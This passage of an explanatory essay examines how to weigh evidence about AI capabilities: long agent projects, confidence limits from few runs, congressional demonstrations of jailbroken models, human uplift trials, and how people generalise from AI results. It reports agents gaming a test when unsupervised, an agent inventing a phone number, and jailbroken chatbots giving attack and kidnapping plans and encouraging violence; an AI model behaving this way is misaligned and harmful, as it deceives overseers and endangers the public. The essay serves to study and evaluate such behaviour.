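Enthusiasts saw months of expert engineering done in days. Critics pointed out that the compiler, as supplied, failed on "hello world", traditionally a beginner's first program. Kapoor and colleagues think people disagreed so sharply partly because Carlini hadn't specified what the project measured. The project was strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-defined task, but weaker evidence that they can produce software fit for everyday use.

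Carlini works for the company that sells Claude, so it helps that anyone can download the code and try it. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) describes a review by Chris Lattner, a leading compiler engineer, who was generally impressed. Carlini had also tried the same project with earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Those earlier failures make it more plausible that the later success came from a better model, though Carlini's methods may also have improved.

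### Why a success can prove more than a failure

A failure is usually weaker evidence about ability than a success, because a bad prompt, a small budget or a broken tool can cause it. Jo and Wilson's notions of slip and guess make it possible to put numbers on this difference. Let s be the probability that a system with the ability fails anyway, and g the probability that a system without it succeeds, by luck or by a shortcut. The likelihood ratios are then

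success, in favour of having the ability: (1 − s) / g

failure, in favour of lacking it: (1 − g) / s

Suppose that on a long task, a capable agent fails half the time and an incapable one succeeds once in a thousand attempts. The capable agent is then 500 times as likely to succeed, while the incapable one is only about twice as likely to fail. Someone who started out 50% confident that an agent was capable should be 99.8% confident after seeing it succeed once, but still 33% confident after seeing it fail once.

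Whether a success or a failure is stronger evidence of what a system knows depends on the task. On a yes-or-no question, a system that knows nothing has a 50% chance of being right. If a knowledgeable system slips 10% of the time, it is 1.8 times as likely as the ignorant one to give a right answer, while the ignorant one is 5 times as likely to give a wrong answer, so the failure is the stronger evidence. Successes are stronger evidence than failures only where luck and shortcuts are unlikely and slips are common.

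Careful documentation of a success mostly serves to show that g is small. Kapoor and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. When the agents worked alone, both failed and produced solutions that gamed the test. With human guidance, one of them succeeded. Someone who saw only the final scores might not be able to tell these outcomes apart, so the logs and the record of human help are important.

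When a system fails, researchers need to show that s is small, which they do through elicitation. If, in the long task above, better tools and a larger budget reduced s from 0.5 to 0.1, the likelihood ratio of a failure would rise from 2 to about 10.

### How much a few runs can prove

Suppose researchers announce a single run in advance and the agent succeeds. If its true success rate were 5% or less, it would succeed at most one time in twenty, so the researchers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is above 5%. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) gives the general rule, the Clopper–Pearson limit. For k successes in m runs, the lower limit at 95% confidence is the 5% quantile of a Beta(k, m − k + 1) distribution. With one success in one run, this distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, so the limit is 5%.

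If the agent fails every time, the calculation gives an upper limit. An agent with success rate p fails n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is poor for very small n but good from about 30 runs upwards.

| Runs announced in advance | If all succeed, the success rate is above | If none succeeds, the success rate is below |
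|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 2 | 22% | 78% |
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 30 | 90% | 10% |
| 100 | 97% | 3% |

Calculating these limits requires knowing the number of runs. One success in 20 runs gives a lower limit of only 0.26% for the success rate, and one in 100 gives 0.05%. If a company publishes a success without saying how many runs it took, readers can safely conclude only that the rate is above zero. The same selection effect makes a viral screenshot poor evidence of an error rate.

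The error bars that researchers usually attach to benchmark scores don't work for a single run. *Position* (2025), a paper on statistics for language model tests, warns against using them for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The usual formula gives a margin of zero when every answer is right, so one success in one run would count as a 100% success rate with no uncertainty. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson score interval instead. A Bayesian who initially considers every success rate equally likely, which is a generous assumption for a task no agent has completed before, would be 95% sure after one success in one run that the rate is above 22%.

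Applying the 5% limit to the iPhone app means trusting the researchers that they made only one full attempt. The result also depends on what counts as success. If a little human help is allowed, the agent succeeded in its only run, so its success rate is above 5%. If any avoidable help counts as failure, the same run failed and the rate is below 95%. Both ranges are so wide that the experiment is almost useless as a measure of reliability, though it is useful as proof of what is possible. The formula doesn't apply to Carlini's project, because Carlini changed the tests when the agents got stuck, which left no fixed procedure whose success rate could be estimated.

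The invented phone number proves that the agent can make one up, and is a good reason to count how often this happens in later runs. It doesn't show that this kind of agent invents phone numbers more than 5% of the time, because the researchers hadn't set out to test for that. They read a long log, in which they might have found many different odd actions, and reported the ones that stood out.

A short series of runs without bad behaviour is not very reassuring either, because the true rate could still be as high as 26% after ten such runs.

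### A well-documented failure

Much of the same team later documented a failure. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two AI research papers that were not yet public, one paper per agent. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, and its goal was to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results at 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections. The agents had done all of the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but made little progress on the research questions.

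The researchers tried to rule out poor elicitation by doing two pilot runs, turning up the model's reasoning setting, extending the deadline by a day and repeating one of the two projects with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own scaffold. The second model failed in much the same ways. Both Claude agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a shortage of money doesn't explain their results. Some doubts remain, because a bug in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research.

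By the arithmetic above, three failures in three runs are consistent with a success rate as high as 63%, even when runs across two research questions and two models are counted as repeats of one experiment. The logs are more informative. Both Claude agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours because of small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. When automatic reviewers rejected their drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, although they had time to start again. These details suggest that the agents lacked judgement and give other researchers something specific to look for in newer models.

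Kirgis and colleagues admit that reading logs leaves a lot to interpretation. The co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had locked themselves into an early conclusion. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and the paper discloses this as a possible bias. The team also surveyed twelve collaborators before sharing any results. The collaborators' median forecast gave the agents a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered another question wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in technical errors they couldn't resolve. Forecasts like these make it harder for anyone to claim afterwards that they had expected the result.

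Unlike a screenshot, a detailed record also lets people re-examine what happened. *Transect* (2026) goes back over one run from these experiments to trace how the research unfolded, where the agent spent its computing budget and how its helper agents worked together.

### Reproducibility, ranking and human help

Kapoor and colleagues concede that open-world evaluations give up the reproducibility that made benchmarks so successful. Nobody can repeat the app experiment exactly, because Apple's review process may change and hints that an agent can look up keep appearing online. Outsiders can use the logs to check what the agent did, but not whether it would do it again. This is a minor weakness if the claim is only that the task is possible, but a serious one for a company deciding how much spam to prepare for. Further runs would help that company more than further analysis of the first. Ten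 successes in a row would put the success rate above 74%, and would cost about $10,000 if each run were as expensive as the first.

They also concede that these tests can't rank models. Suppose one agent succeeds at a task 60% of the time, another succeeds 30% of the time, and each gets one run. The better agent wins 42% of the time, the worse agent wins 12%, and they tie 46%. A headline reporting that one company's agent did something and a rival's didn't is therefore weak evidence that the first agent is better.

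The third concession, that human help makes it unclear how much the agent achieved, is probably the most damaging when a result reaches the public. An engineer at the internet company Cloudflare used Claude to rebuild Next.js, a popular tool for making websites, and reported covering 94% of its functions for about $1,100. Later analysis showed that people had already written the tests and much of the underlying software. The same doubt applies on a smaller scale to the iPhone app. The researchers classed the OpenClaw crash as an infrastructure problem and describe this as a judgement call, but someone who wants to know whether agents can work unattended might well count the crash as a failure. The researchers listed all five interventions, so readers can make their own count.

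A well-documented result differs from an anecdote mainly in that readers can check it. Readers of the app experiment know which model and scaffold the team used, what counted as success, how many full attempts there were, who helped and what it cost, and they can look for mistakes in the logs. The company with the weekend agent, in the opening example, offered none of this. Length and difficulty don't make up for missing records. Kapoor and colleagues' survey of earlier tests includes one in which an OpenAI employee's agent worked for 25 hours and produced 35,000 lines of code for a design tool. The published account describes how the agent planned and checked its work, but has no substantive analysis of what the finished tool can and can't do, and nobody outside the company has evaluated it.

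Some selection effects remain even when a result is well documented, because researchers choose which tasks to try and a company can choose which results to publish. Carlini's account of the earlier models and Kirgis and colleagues' rejected papers are valuable partly because readers who see only a group's successes can't tell how many failures it didn't publish.

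## The case for showing lawmakers live demonstrations

Few legislators will read an AI agent's logs. They vote on farm subsidies, defence and health care as well as technology, and most have no training in computing. People who give live demonstrations argue that legislators who try an AI system themselves will understand things they wouldn't learn from a briefing paper.

### What the demonstrators argue

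CivAI, a US non-profit, shows officials and community groups software demonstrations "instead of research papers and abstract discussion". It has given more than 100 briefings since 2023 and describes its work as a new kind of evidence that is "incontrovertible because users can interact with it firsthand".

At an event for legislative staff in Sacramento in May 2025, CivAI presented scam emails, false news stories and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people). Its founders made these with publicly available tools and personal details from the web. Josh Lowenthal, a member of the California State Assembly, let them imitate his voice and image and called the copies "strikingly accurate". According to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*, the founders don't recommend particular laws. One of them, Siddharth Hiregowdara, wants legislators to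 act on the current state of the technology, not "some outdated impression of it". His concern is reasonable, since someone whose idea of AI dates from the glue-on-pizza answer of 2024 could badly underestimate current systems.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation, had a more political aim when it brought research groups from 14 universities to a House office building on 24 February 2025. Representative Bill Foster and many congressional staff tried systems that designed new viruses, created audio deepfakes and misrepresented drone deployments. In *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025), the organisation's director expressed confidence that the exhibition would "help motivate Congress to pass legislation".

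Some officials make the same case. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, calls Congress "usually reactive and not proactive". After Anthropic showed the committee its Mythos model, he said that anybody who watched such a demonstration would understand the need to act soon, as quoted in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed* (2026). Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after ‘closed-door demo’ of new tech* (2026) quotes his estimate that 95% of fellow members don't understand what is going on. Pedro Allende, under secretary for science and technology at the Department of Homeland Security, said that "seeing is believing" and that typing in an attack plan and watching the reply is "irreplaceable in the eyes of a congressperson".

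The case for live demonstrations is strongest when the audience can judge the output. Lowenthal knows his own voice, so a good copy of it proves to him that the software can imitate it convincingly. The staff who watched a system design a virus could not tell whether the virus would work, so the demonstration showed them only that the system had produced a design.

### Two demonstrations for the House

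The National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE) is based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha and supported by the Department of Homeland Security. On 22 April 2026, its researchers and students let members of the House use jailbroken models in a closed session. Politico reported that the briefing was open to all House members, but NCITE later said it was for the 33-member Homeland Security Committee. NCITE (2026) names five members who took part, all Republicans (Garbarino, Andrew Ogles, Sheri Biggs, Gabe Evans and Matt Van Epps), though the committee called the session bipartisan.

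Members and students typed questions about attacks, explosives and other violence. Garbarino asked how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Evans, giving the example of how to make a nuclear bomb, said the models "gave answers to all of those things". Another Republican, August Pfluger, called it "really scary". Ogles, who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, was struck that most of the tools were "readily off-the-shelf and easy to access".

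The Politico article reprinted in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026) describes only one comparison. In NCITE's research, users asked an ordinary model and a jailbroken one to plan an attack on the country's 250th anniversary celebration in Washington. The ordinary model refused, and the jailbroken one gave step-by-step instructions.

NCITE returned on 1 September with six researchers and eight students for an all-day exhibition in the committee's hearing room. Visitors to its seven laptop stations could see how jailbroken models might radicalise users, propose targets, create propaganda or predict the outcome of an attack (NCITE, 2026). Garbarino came again, and other visitors included Representatives Adrian Smith, Vince Fong, Eli Crane and Don Bacon, who hadn't known that such models existed.

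Three congressional staffers at one laptop asked a chatbot how to plan a terrorist attack and got detailed instructions. When one of them typed, "Should I do this?" the chatbot replied, "Yes, you should." A staffer for a Louisiana member called it "a real wake-up call".

Neither Politico's report nor NCITE's accounts mention a comparison with web search, or an expert who checked whether the answers were right. Adding an eighth laptop with only a search engine would have cost little.

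These sessions were still better evidence than a screenshot. Members chose their own questions and saw the replies appear, so they could rule out forgery and knew roughly how many attempts there had been. But the presenters chose the models and, in April, concealed their names. Concealing the names avoids advertising dangerous software but also prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

Details of a demonstration can also change in the retelling. In June, Punchbowl News reported Garbarino's remark that an unspecified model had produced a detailed kidnapping plan in 30 seconds. Raw Story presented this as part of Anthropic's demonstration of Mythos. The plan sounds much more like the answer Garbarino got from a jailbroken model in April. If so, within about two months, retellings had attributed the answer to a different company's event and a far more advanced model, and had changed the response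 time from three seconds to 30.

Ogles said in a video after the April session that the software was available on "kind of the black market" and that people could use it to "build weapons of mass destruction". As NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* points out, the websites that host these models are not black markets. And nothing the participants described showed that anyone could build such a weapon with a chatbot's help.

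### From a jailbroken model to an attack

Getting from what the members saw to what Ogles concluded takes five steps:

1. A model's refusals can be absent.
2. The model then writes what the user asks for.
3. What it writes is correct.
4. It helps the user more than a web search would.
5. This makes harm more likely.

The NCITE events showed the first two. A single answer was enough to disprove the belief that every AI model refuses such requests.

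The same answer provides almost no evidence about the fourth step. *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), from the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, reports tests of 27 models with almost 2,500 prompts based on how terrorists use AI. Two jailbroken models complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Such a model will print a plan whether or not the plan is any better than what a search engine would find. If useful and useless models both comply about 95% of the time, watching one comply has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it shouldn't change anyone's opinion of how useful the model is.

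The third step is plausible for many questions. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that AI models have "far surpassed PhD-level experts" in some areas of chemistry and biology. Those results come from the most advanced systems. The models people can download and strip of their refusals are somewhat weaker, though NPR cites an estimate by Bengio and colleagues that they are less than a year behind. Still, a model can answer one question very well and get the next one wrong, and a legislator usually can't tell whether a given answer is right.

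Companies and their critics often argue about the fourth step without data on what people can do with a chatbot's answers. After a study in March 2026 found that chatbots would help users plot attacks, Google replied that its current model had given no "actionable" information beyond what is in a library or on the open web. The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026) reports that Google based this on an internal review. Settling the matter would require comparing how well people do with the chatbot and without it, because even a careful reading of its answers can't show that difference.

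### Comparing people with and without AI

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define human uplift studies as randomised trials or similar methods that measure how access to AI affects people's performance. Early studies found little uplift. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that an OpenAI trial with 100 participants found at most a mild, statistically insignificant benefit from GPT-4 over the internet for planning biological threats. The research organisation RAND found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans. More recent trials have tested better models, and their results depend heavily on the kind of task.

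In the trial most like the scene in the hearing room, researchers asked 527 people with little or no relevant training to write plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used an unreleased AI model, and others had only a search engine. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which involved AI. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, 2026) decided in advance to count an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the scoring scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they revised an earlier plan with it.

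Only the radiological plans met this standard. Yet experts rated the model's instruction as at least as good as an expert's in 69% of the chemical cases they assessed, 68% of the radiological, 26% of the nuclear and 19% of the biological. The chemical result shows why a demonstration can mislead. A member of Congress shown those answers would have seen expert-level text, and an expert in the room might have confirmed it, but people with a search engine wrote plans that were about as good technically.

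The standard was strict, so missing it doesn't prove that the model didn't help. People who revised their chemical plans with AI improved the practical parts, such as avoiding detection, but not enough to meet the standard. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores reflect experts' opinions about what would work. Most of the researchers were from Amazon, which was deciding how to release the model. They report that after further safety training and better filtering, the model no longer exceeded their thresholds.

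AI gave much more help with biology problems that people could solve at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions from eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also did better than experts without it on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that many participants didn't know how to use them well. If so, AI could help people more as they get better at using it, even if the models stay the same.

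*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work by hand. Over eight weeks, 153 novices had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions to work on tasks that modelled parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had the internet, and the other also had leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with some of their safety systems switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

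That result is weaker evidence against uplift than it looks. So few people finished that the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter to AI raising it 2.6 times. The researchers calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. There were signs of a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though not significantly, and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks put the benefit at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

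By the end, participants without AI had become more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI thought it was less helpful than they had at the start. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. A visitor who spends a few minutes at a laptop sees the AI's fluent answer but not the weeks of failed laboratory work that may follow.

RAND ran a hacking trial for UK AISI with 157 people of different skill levels, half of whom had AI tools. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) found that AI had mostly insignificant effects on whether people completed a whole simulated attack. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical skills. Novices gained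 most on the first questions, where AI seemed to give them some basic skills or the motivation to continue.

A trial can also lack a control group that works without AI. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which 20 novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, half with a new model and half with Kimi K3, an existing one. Seventeen of them scored zero, and the developer concluded that neither model offers material uplift. That conclusion is fair for those 17, since they couldn't have scored lower without AI. But one participant using Kimi scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total. Without a control group, the trial can't show whether this person needed the model, and an unusually able novice may matter most for security.

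Apart from the test of Beam, these trials used models that were available in 2025 or had not yet been released. UK AISI found that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete unassisted was doubling roughly every eight months, so a trial that takes a year to run and publish will describe outdated systems. A live demonstration can use a model that came out last week, which is an advantage as long as the audience doesn't take the demonstration as a measure of uplift.

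None of the trials covered kidnapping, shootings or attacks with ordinary explosives, which are closer to much of what the members typed. The nearest evidence is Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, in which about a third of all responses were judged to give usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. That figure is worrying, but nobody compared what people could do with and without the responses. In Gupta and colleagues' trial, expert-level text often failed to produce better plans.

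### From help to harm

Even a well-measured uplift in the success rate of attacks doesn't show how many more attacks will succeed, because AI may also change how many people attempt them. If N people attempt an attack and each succeeds with probability p, the expected number of successful attacks is N × p. For example, a hypothetical 200 attempts with a 1% success rate would lead to two expected successes. If AI raises the success rate to 1.5%, the expected number rises to three. If it also encourages another 100 people to try, the expected number rises to 4.5.

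Uplift trials measure changes in p but reveal little about N, because researchers recruit the participants and tell them what to attempt. The "Yes, you should" reply is more relevant to N. Samuel Hunter, who co-led the NCITE demonstrations, told NPR that encouragement worries him more than information. He described a cheerful chatbot praising the idea of building a bomb to someone with no other social connection. Such encouragement could do harm even if the instructions were wrong or easy to find elsewhere, so the potential harm doesn't depend on the third and fourth steps. But one reply at the end of a conversation about planning an attack shows only that a jailbroken model can encourage violence, not how often models do so or whether it changes what anyone does.

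Some attackers do consult chatbots. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the man behind the Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion in January 2025 used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives, and that a 16-year-old in Finland spent months refining a plan with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates. Tech Against Terrorism counts more than 30 public cases, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI acted as an "operational assistant" in extremist or mass violence. These cases make it hard to dismiss the danger as hypothetical, but they don't show how many of the attacks would have happened anyway, since the same people could also have used a search engine.

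### Is it useful to show that a safeguard is missing?

Demonstrators can reply that a demonstration can teach a legislator something important without giving a complete account of the danger. Anyone can download a jailbroken model for free and run it on their own computer, where no company can see the questions or withdraw the model. Before September, Bacon could reasonably have assumed that the safety rules of a few large companies covered the problem. A law that only required AI companies to make their chatbots refuse dangerous requests would not affect downloaded models. A legislator can learn this in a few minutes at a laptop, and it is true whatever the uplift trials find.

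There is also some evidence that safeguards make a difference. Hunter and Elson (2025), in *AI-Driven Malevolent Creativity*, report on earlier studies by the two researchers who led the demonstrations, in which people came up with ideas in response to a social threat. An AI tool with ethical constraints suppressed harmful ideas. This supports the comparison between a model that refuses and one that doesn't. But the report goes further than its evidence when it suggests that safeguards can prevent people from planning attacks, because the studies measured ideas in an experiment, which is very different from planning an attack.

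The side-by-side comparison also makes ordinary chatbots look safer than they are. Across the 27 models that Tech Against Terrorism tested, only 57% of responses were full refusals, and compliance rose from 17% to 42% when testers presented the same request as research. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 89.6% of novices reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards. In the hacking trial, half the people with AI met refusals, but many kept asking, and the refusals mainly slowed them down. A legislator who has watched one model refuse and another comply may conclude that only jailbroken models are dangerous, but the Las Vegas attacker used an ordinary commercial product.

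Lawmakers who know that safeguards can be absent still have to decide what to do about it. Models that don't refuse requests have legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and simulating terrorist attacks for the police, and restricting the models would hinder that work. Whether restrictions are justified depends on how much these models add to what people can already do (their "uplift"), which neither NCITE event measured. Lawmakers who are convinced only that jailbroken models exist and answer almost anything could still support Aguirre and colleagues' recommendation that regulators require AI developers to report how much uplift their models provide.

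## What people infer from one AI failure or success

A genuine, well-documented example can still mislead, because viewers use it to guess what else the system can do. Someone who has seen a chatbot miscount the letters in a word may not trust it with a spreadsheet, and someone who has watched an agent publish an app may assume it can also handle the company's invoices. Researchers have tested these guesses by showing people one or more results from an AI system and asking them to predict the next one or bet on it.

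### Human projection

When a person makes a mistake, it usually reveals more about their ability if the task was easy. A bookkeeper who can't add two numbers is probably bad at the rest of the job, while one who misses an obscure tax rule may be excellent. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people apply the same reasoning to AI, assuming that what is easy or hard for people is also easy or hard for AI. They call this human projection.

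In their model, a viewer thinks of every worker, human or machine, as having a single level of ability θ, and of every task as having a difficulty δ. The chance of success rises with θ and falls with δ. The viewer knows how hard a task is for people (δᴴ) but has only a vague idea of how hard it is for an AI system (δᴬ), and so uses a mixture of the two:

perceived AI difficulty = λδᴴ + (1 − λ)δᴬ

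The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the viewer projects human difficulty onto the AI. At 0, the viewer correctly judges how hard tasks are for the AI, and at 1, the viewer judges only by how hard they are for humans.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a strong pupil solves 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak pupil solves 80% and 15%. Now suppose there are also two AI models whose errors have nothing to do with human difficulty. The better one solves 90% of all problems and the worse one 60%, whether people find them easy or hard. Each result then has these likelihood ratios:

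| Observed result | Pupils | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy problem | 20 in favour of weak | 4 in favour of worse |
| Fails a hard problem | 2.1 in favour of weak | 4 in favour of worse |
| Solves an easy problem | 1.2 in favour of strong | 1.5 in favour of better |
| Solves a hard problem | 4 in favour of strong | 1.5 in favour of better |

A viewer who judges AI models as if they were pupils will read too much into a failure on an easy task or a success on a hard one. If the viewer starts out thinking that either of two models is equally likely to be the better one, seeing one model fail an easy task will make the viewer 95% sure that it is the worse one, when 80% would be right. Seeing it succeed at a hard task instead will make the viewer 80% sure that it is the better one, when 60% would be right. People also like to share these two kinds of example.

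Dreyfuss and Raux accept that projection can be rational. Most users know very little about how an AI system works, so asking how a person would do is a sensible first guess. A user who ignored difficulty would avoid the error but might learn more slowly. Projection misleads users only to the extent that what is hard for AI differs from what is hard for people, as it did when ChatGPT passed the exam for an MBA course but miscounted the r's in "strawberry". The agent that published an iPhone app made a similar mistake when it asked for login details it already had.

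### ChatGPT on school mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the model with 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics, ranging from fourth grade to the end of high school. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults recruited online who got it wrong. These adults answered correctly about 95% of the time on the easiest tenth of the problems and 21% of the time on the hardest tenth.

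The researchers also gave the problems to ChatGPT in August 2023, using the 3 August version of GPT-3.5, according to the study's preregistration, *Human learning about AI performance* (AEA RCT Registry). ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person, but it failed about one in five at every level of difficulty, a pattern that none of the people who took the test showed.

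In December 2023, 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each of ten problems, and 222 others made the same estimates for a randomly chosen person. Both groups earned money for accurate predictions. To avoid hinting at the hypothesis, the instructions didn't mention difficulty, and neither group knew about the other. The average estimate for ChatGPT, 80%, was nearly right, but people expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, when its actual success rate hardly changed with difficulty. Predictions explained 39% of the variation in actual results for people but only 0.2% for ChatGPT.

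The next part of the experiment is closer to seeing a single post. In it, 830 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved one of the hardest problems, and 231 made the same estimate for another person. They then saw one real result on a different problem and revised their estimate. Success on a hard problem raised the estimate for ChatGPT by about 13 percentage points more than success on an easy one. Failure on an easy problem lowered it by about 5 points more than failure on a hard one. (These figures come from multiplying the study's regression slopes, 0.164 and 0.068, by the gaps in difficulty between the easy and hard problems shown.) The same calculation gives about 16 and 11 points for people judging another person.

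Projection was much weaker for failures than for successes, although embarrassing failures are the usual example of it. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may also compare the two tasks directly. Everyone was predicting how AI would do on a hard problem, so its failure on an easy one may have seemed less relevant. The experiment can't show how failure on an easy task changes what people expect of AI on other easy tasks.

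Projecting human difficulty onto AI also misleads more for some models than for others. The researchers gave the same problems to two other systems of that time, GPT-4 and Google's Bard. GPT-4 solved around 95% of them. Bard's success rate fell by about 0.3 percentage points for each point of human difficulty, almost the same as the 0.32 that participants expected from ChatGPT. People who projected human difficulty onto Bard would have overrated it, but correctly predicted that it struggled most with the problems humans find hardest.

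GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so its error rate on school problems doesn't show how well current models perform. The findings about people may last longer, but they also reflect the time of the study, when almost all participants had heard of ChatGPT or similar systems but fewer than a quarter reported ever having used one.

### Using AI for everything or not at all

Someone who thinks of ability as a single level will find it hard to accept that an AI system is better than people at hard tasks and worse at easy ones. They would expect a system that does better at the hard tasks to have more ability, and so to do better at the easy ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that a firm reasoning this way uses AI for both kinds of task or for neither, even when splitting the work between AI and people would be more profitable.

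In one experiment, 117 participants each made 60 choices between a person and an AI system and saw the result of every choice. People succeeded on 78% of one set of problems and 23% of the other, while the AI succeeded on 66% of both. The best policy was to use the AI only for the second set. At the end, participants decided whether a person or the AI should handle ten more problems of each kind.

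Half the participants saw the AI presented much as companies present their chatbots, with a name and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other half saw a neutral "black box" with no human features. In the chatbot group, 34% chose the AI for everything, compared with 15% in the "black box" group. The share who picked the best policy was 55% in the chatbot group and 73% in the "black box" group.

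The researchers chose problems that made over-adoption as likely as possible, so 34% isn't an estimate of how common over-adoption is in offices. Each group also had fewer than 60 people, and the true effect of the neutral presentation could be from about 3 to 34 percentage points. Still, a third of the first group made this mistake even after 60 rounds of feedback. Viewers of a company's clip see only one success, often from a product with a name and a friendly manner.

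### Errors that no person would make

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran an experiment with a real product, a chatbot called Dewey on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to an answer that people have written or checked. Its advice is sound, but sometimes it answers the wrong question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is as useless as one about brands of baby food, but it is a much less strange mistake and one that a person might make.

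The researchers searched about 2,200 real conversations for pairs in which users had asked the same thing and got useless answers. Parents rated how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question in that way. In five pairs, the two answers were equally useless but clearly differed in how reasonable they seemed.

In the experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents read three good answers and then two bad ones from the chatbot Dewey. One group saw reasonable errors and the other saw strange ones. The strange errors lowered people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable errors did, and their trust by 75% more. Participants could then choose a link to the chatbot or to a list of parenting articles. Of those who saw the reasonable errors, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw the strange ones.

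Within three weeks, only about 15 people in the first group (3.3%) and about 6 in the second (1.3%) had asked Dewey a question. This difference is barely statistically significant, and the result for the link is much more certain.

The choice of example shifted people's opinions even though both groups were judging the same chatbot, Dewey, and the researchers had picked the errors. In other cases, a strange error could be a sign of a worse system, since one that confuses car seats with baby food might make more mistakes overall than one that confuses brands with installation. Users also shift opinions through their choice of example when they pass on the strangest answer they can find, rather than ordinary mistakes like Dewey's, which would probably not have gone viral.

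### How far people generalise

A viral AI failure in arithmetic does more damage to public understanding if people also draw conclusions about the AI's other abilities. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalize from one answer to other questions in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 sets of benchmark tasks, on subjects including mathematics, literature, law and business.

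For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing an answer to one didn't change people's beliefs about the other. The researchers therefore used an algorithm to find pairs more likely to change people's beliefs, and collected 18,972 responses in all. Because of this targeting, the responses can't show how often people generalise in everyday life. They do show that people generalise consistently, since a fairly small language model could learn to predict from the text of two questions whether an answer to one would change beliefs about the other.

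Vafa and colleagues give an example of how this can make a better model worse in practice. One model answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. A second also answers every arithmetic question correctly, and can do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Users correctly conclude that the first is only good for arithmetic, so they only ask it arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. The second impresses them, so they use it for all three subjects. If they ask equal numbers of questions in each, it gets a third of them wrong.

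Vafa and colleagues used their model of how people generalise to estimate how well several language models would do on the questions people would choose to give them. Larger models did better when mistakes mattered little, but the largest, such as GPT-4, could do worse when mistakes mattered a lot, because people became overconfident after a short interaction. These choices were predicted, and nobody in the study relied on GPT-4 for anything important, but the results are still a reason to worry about impressive successes as well as embarrassing failures.

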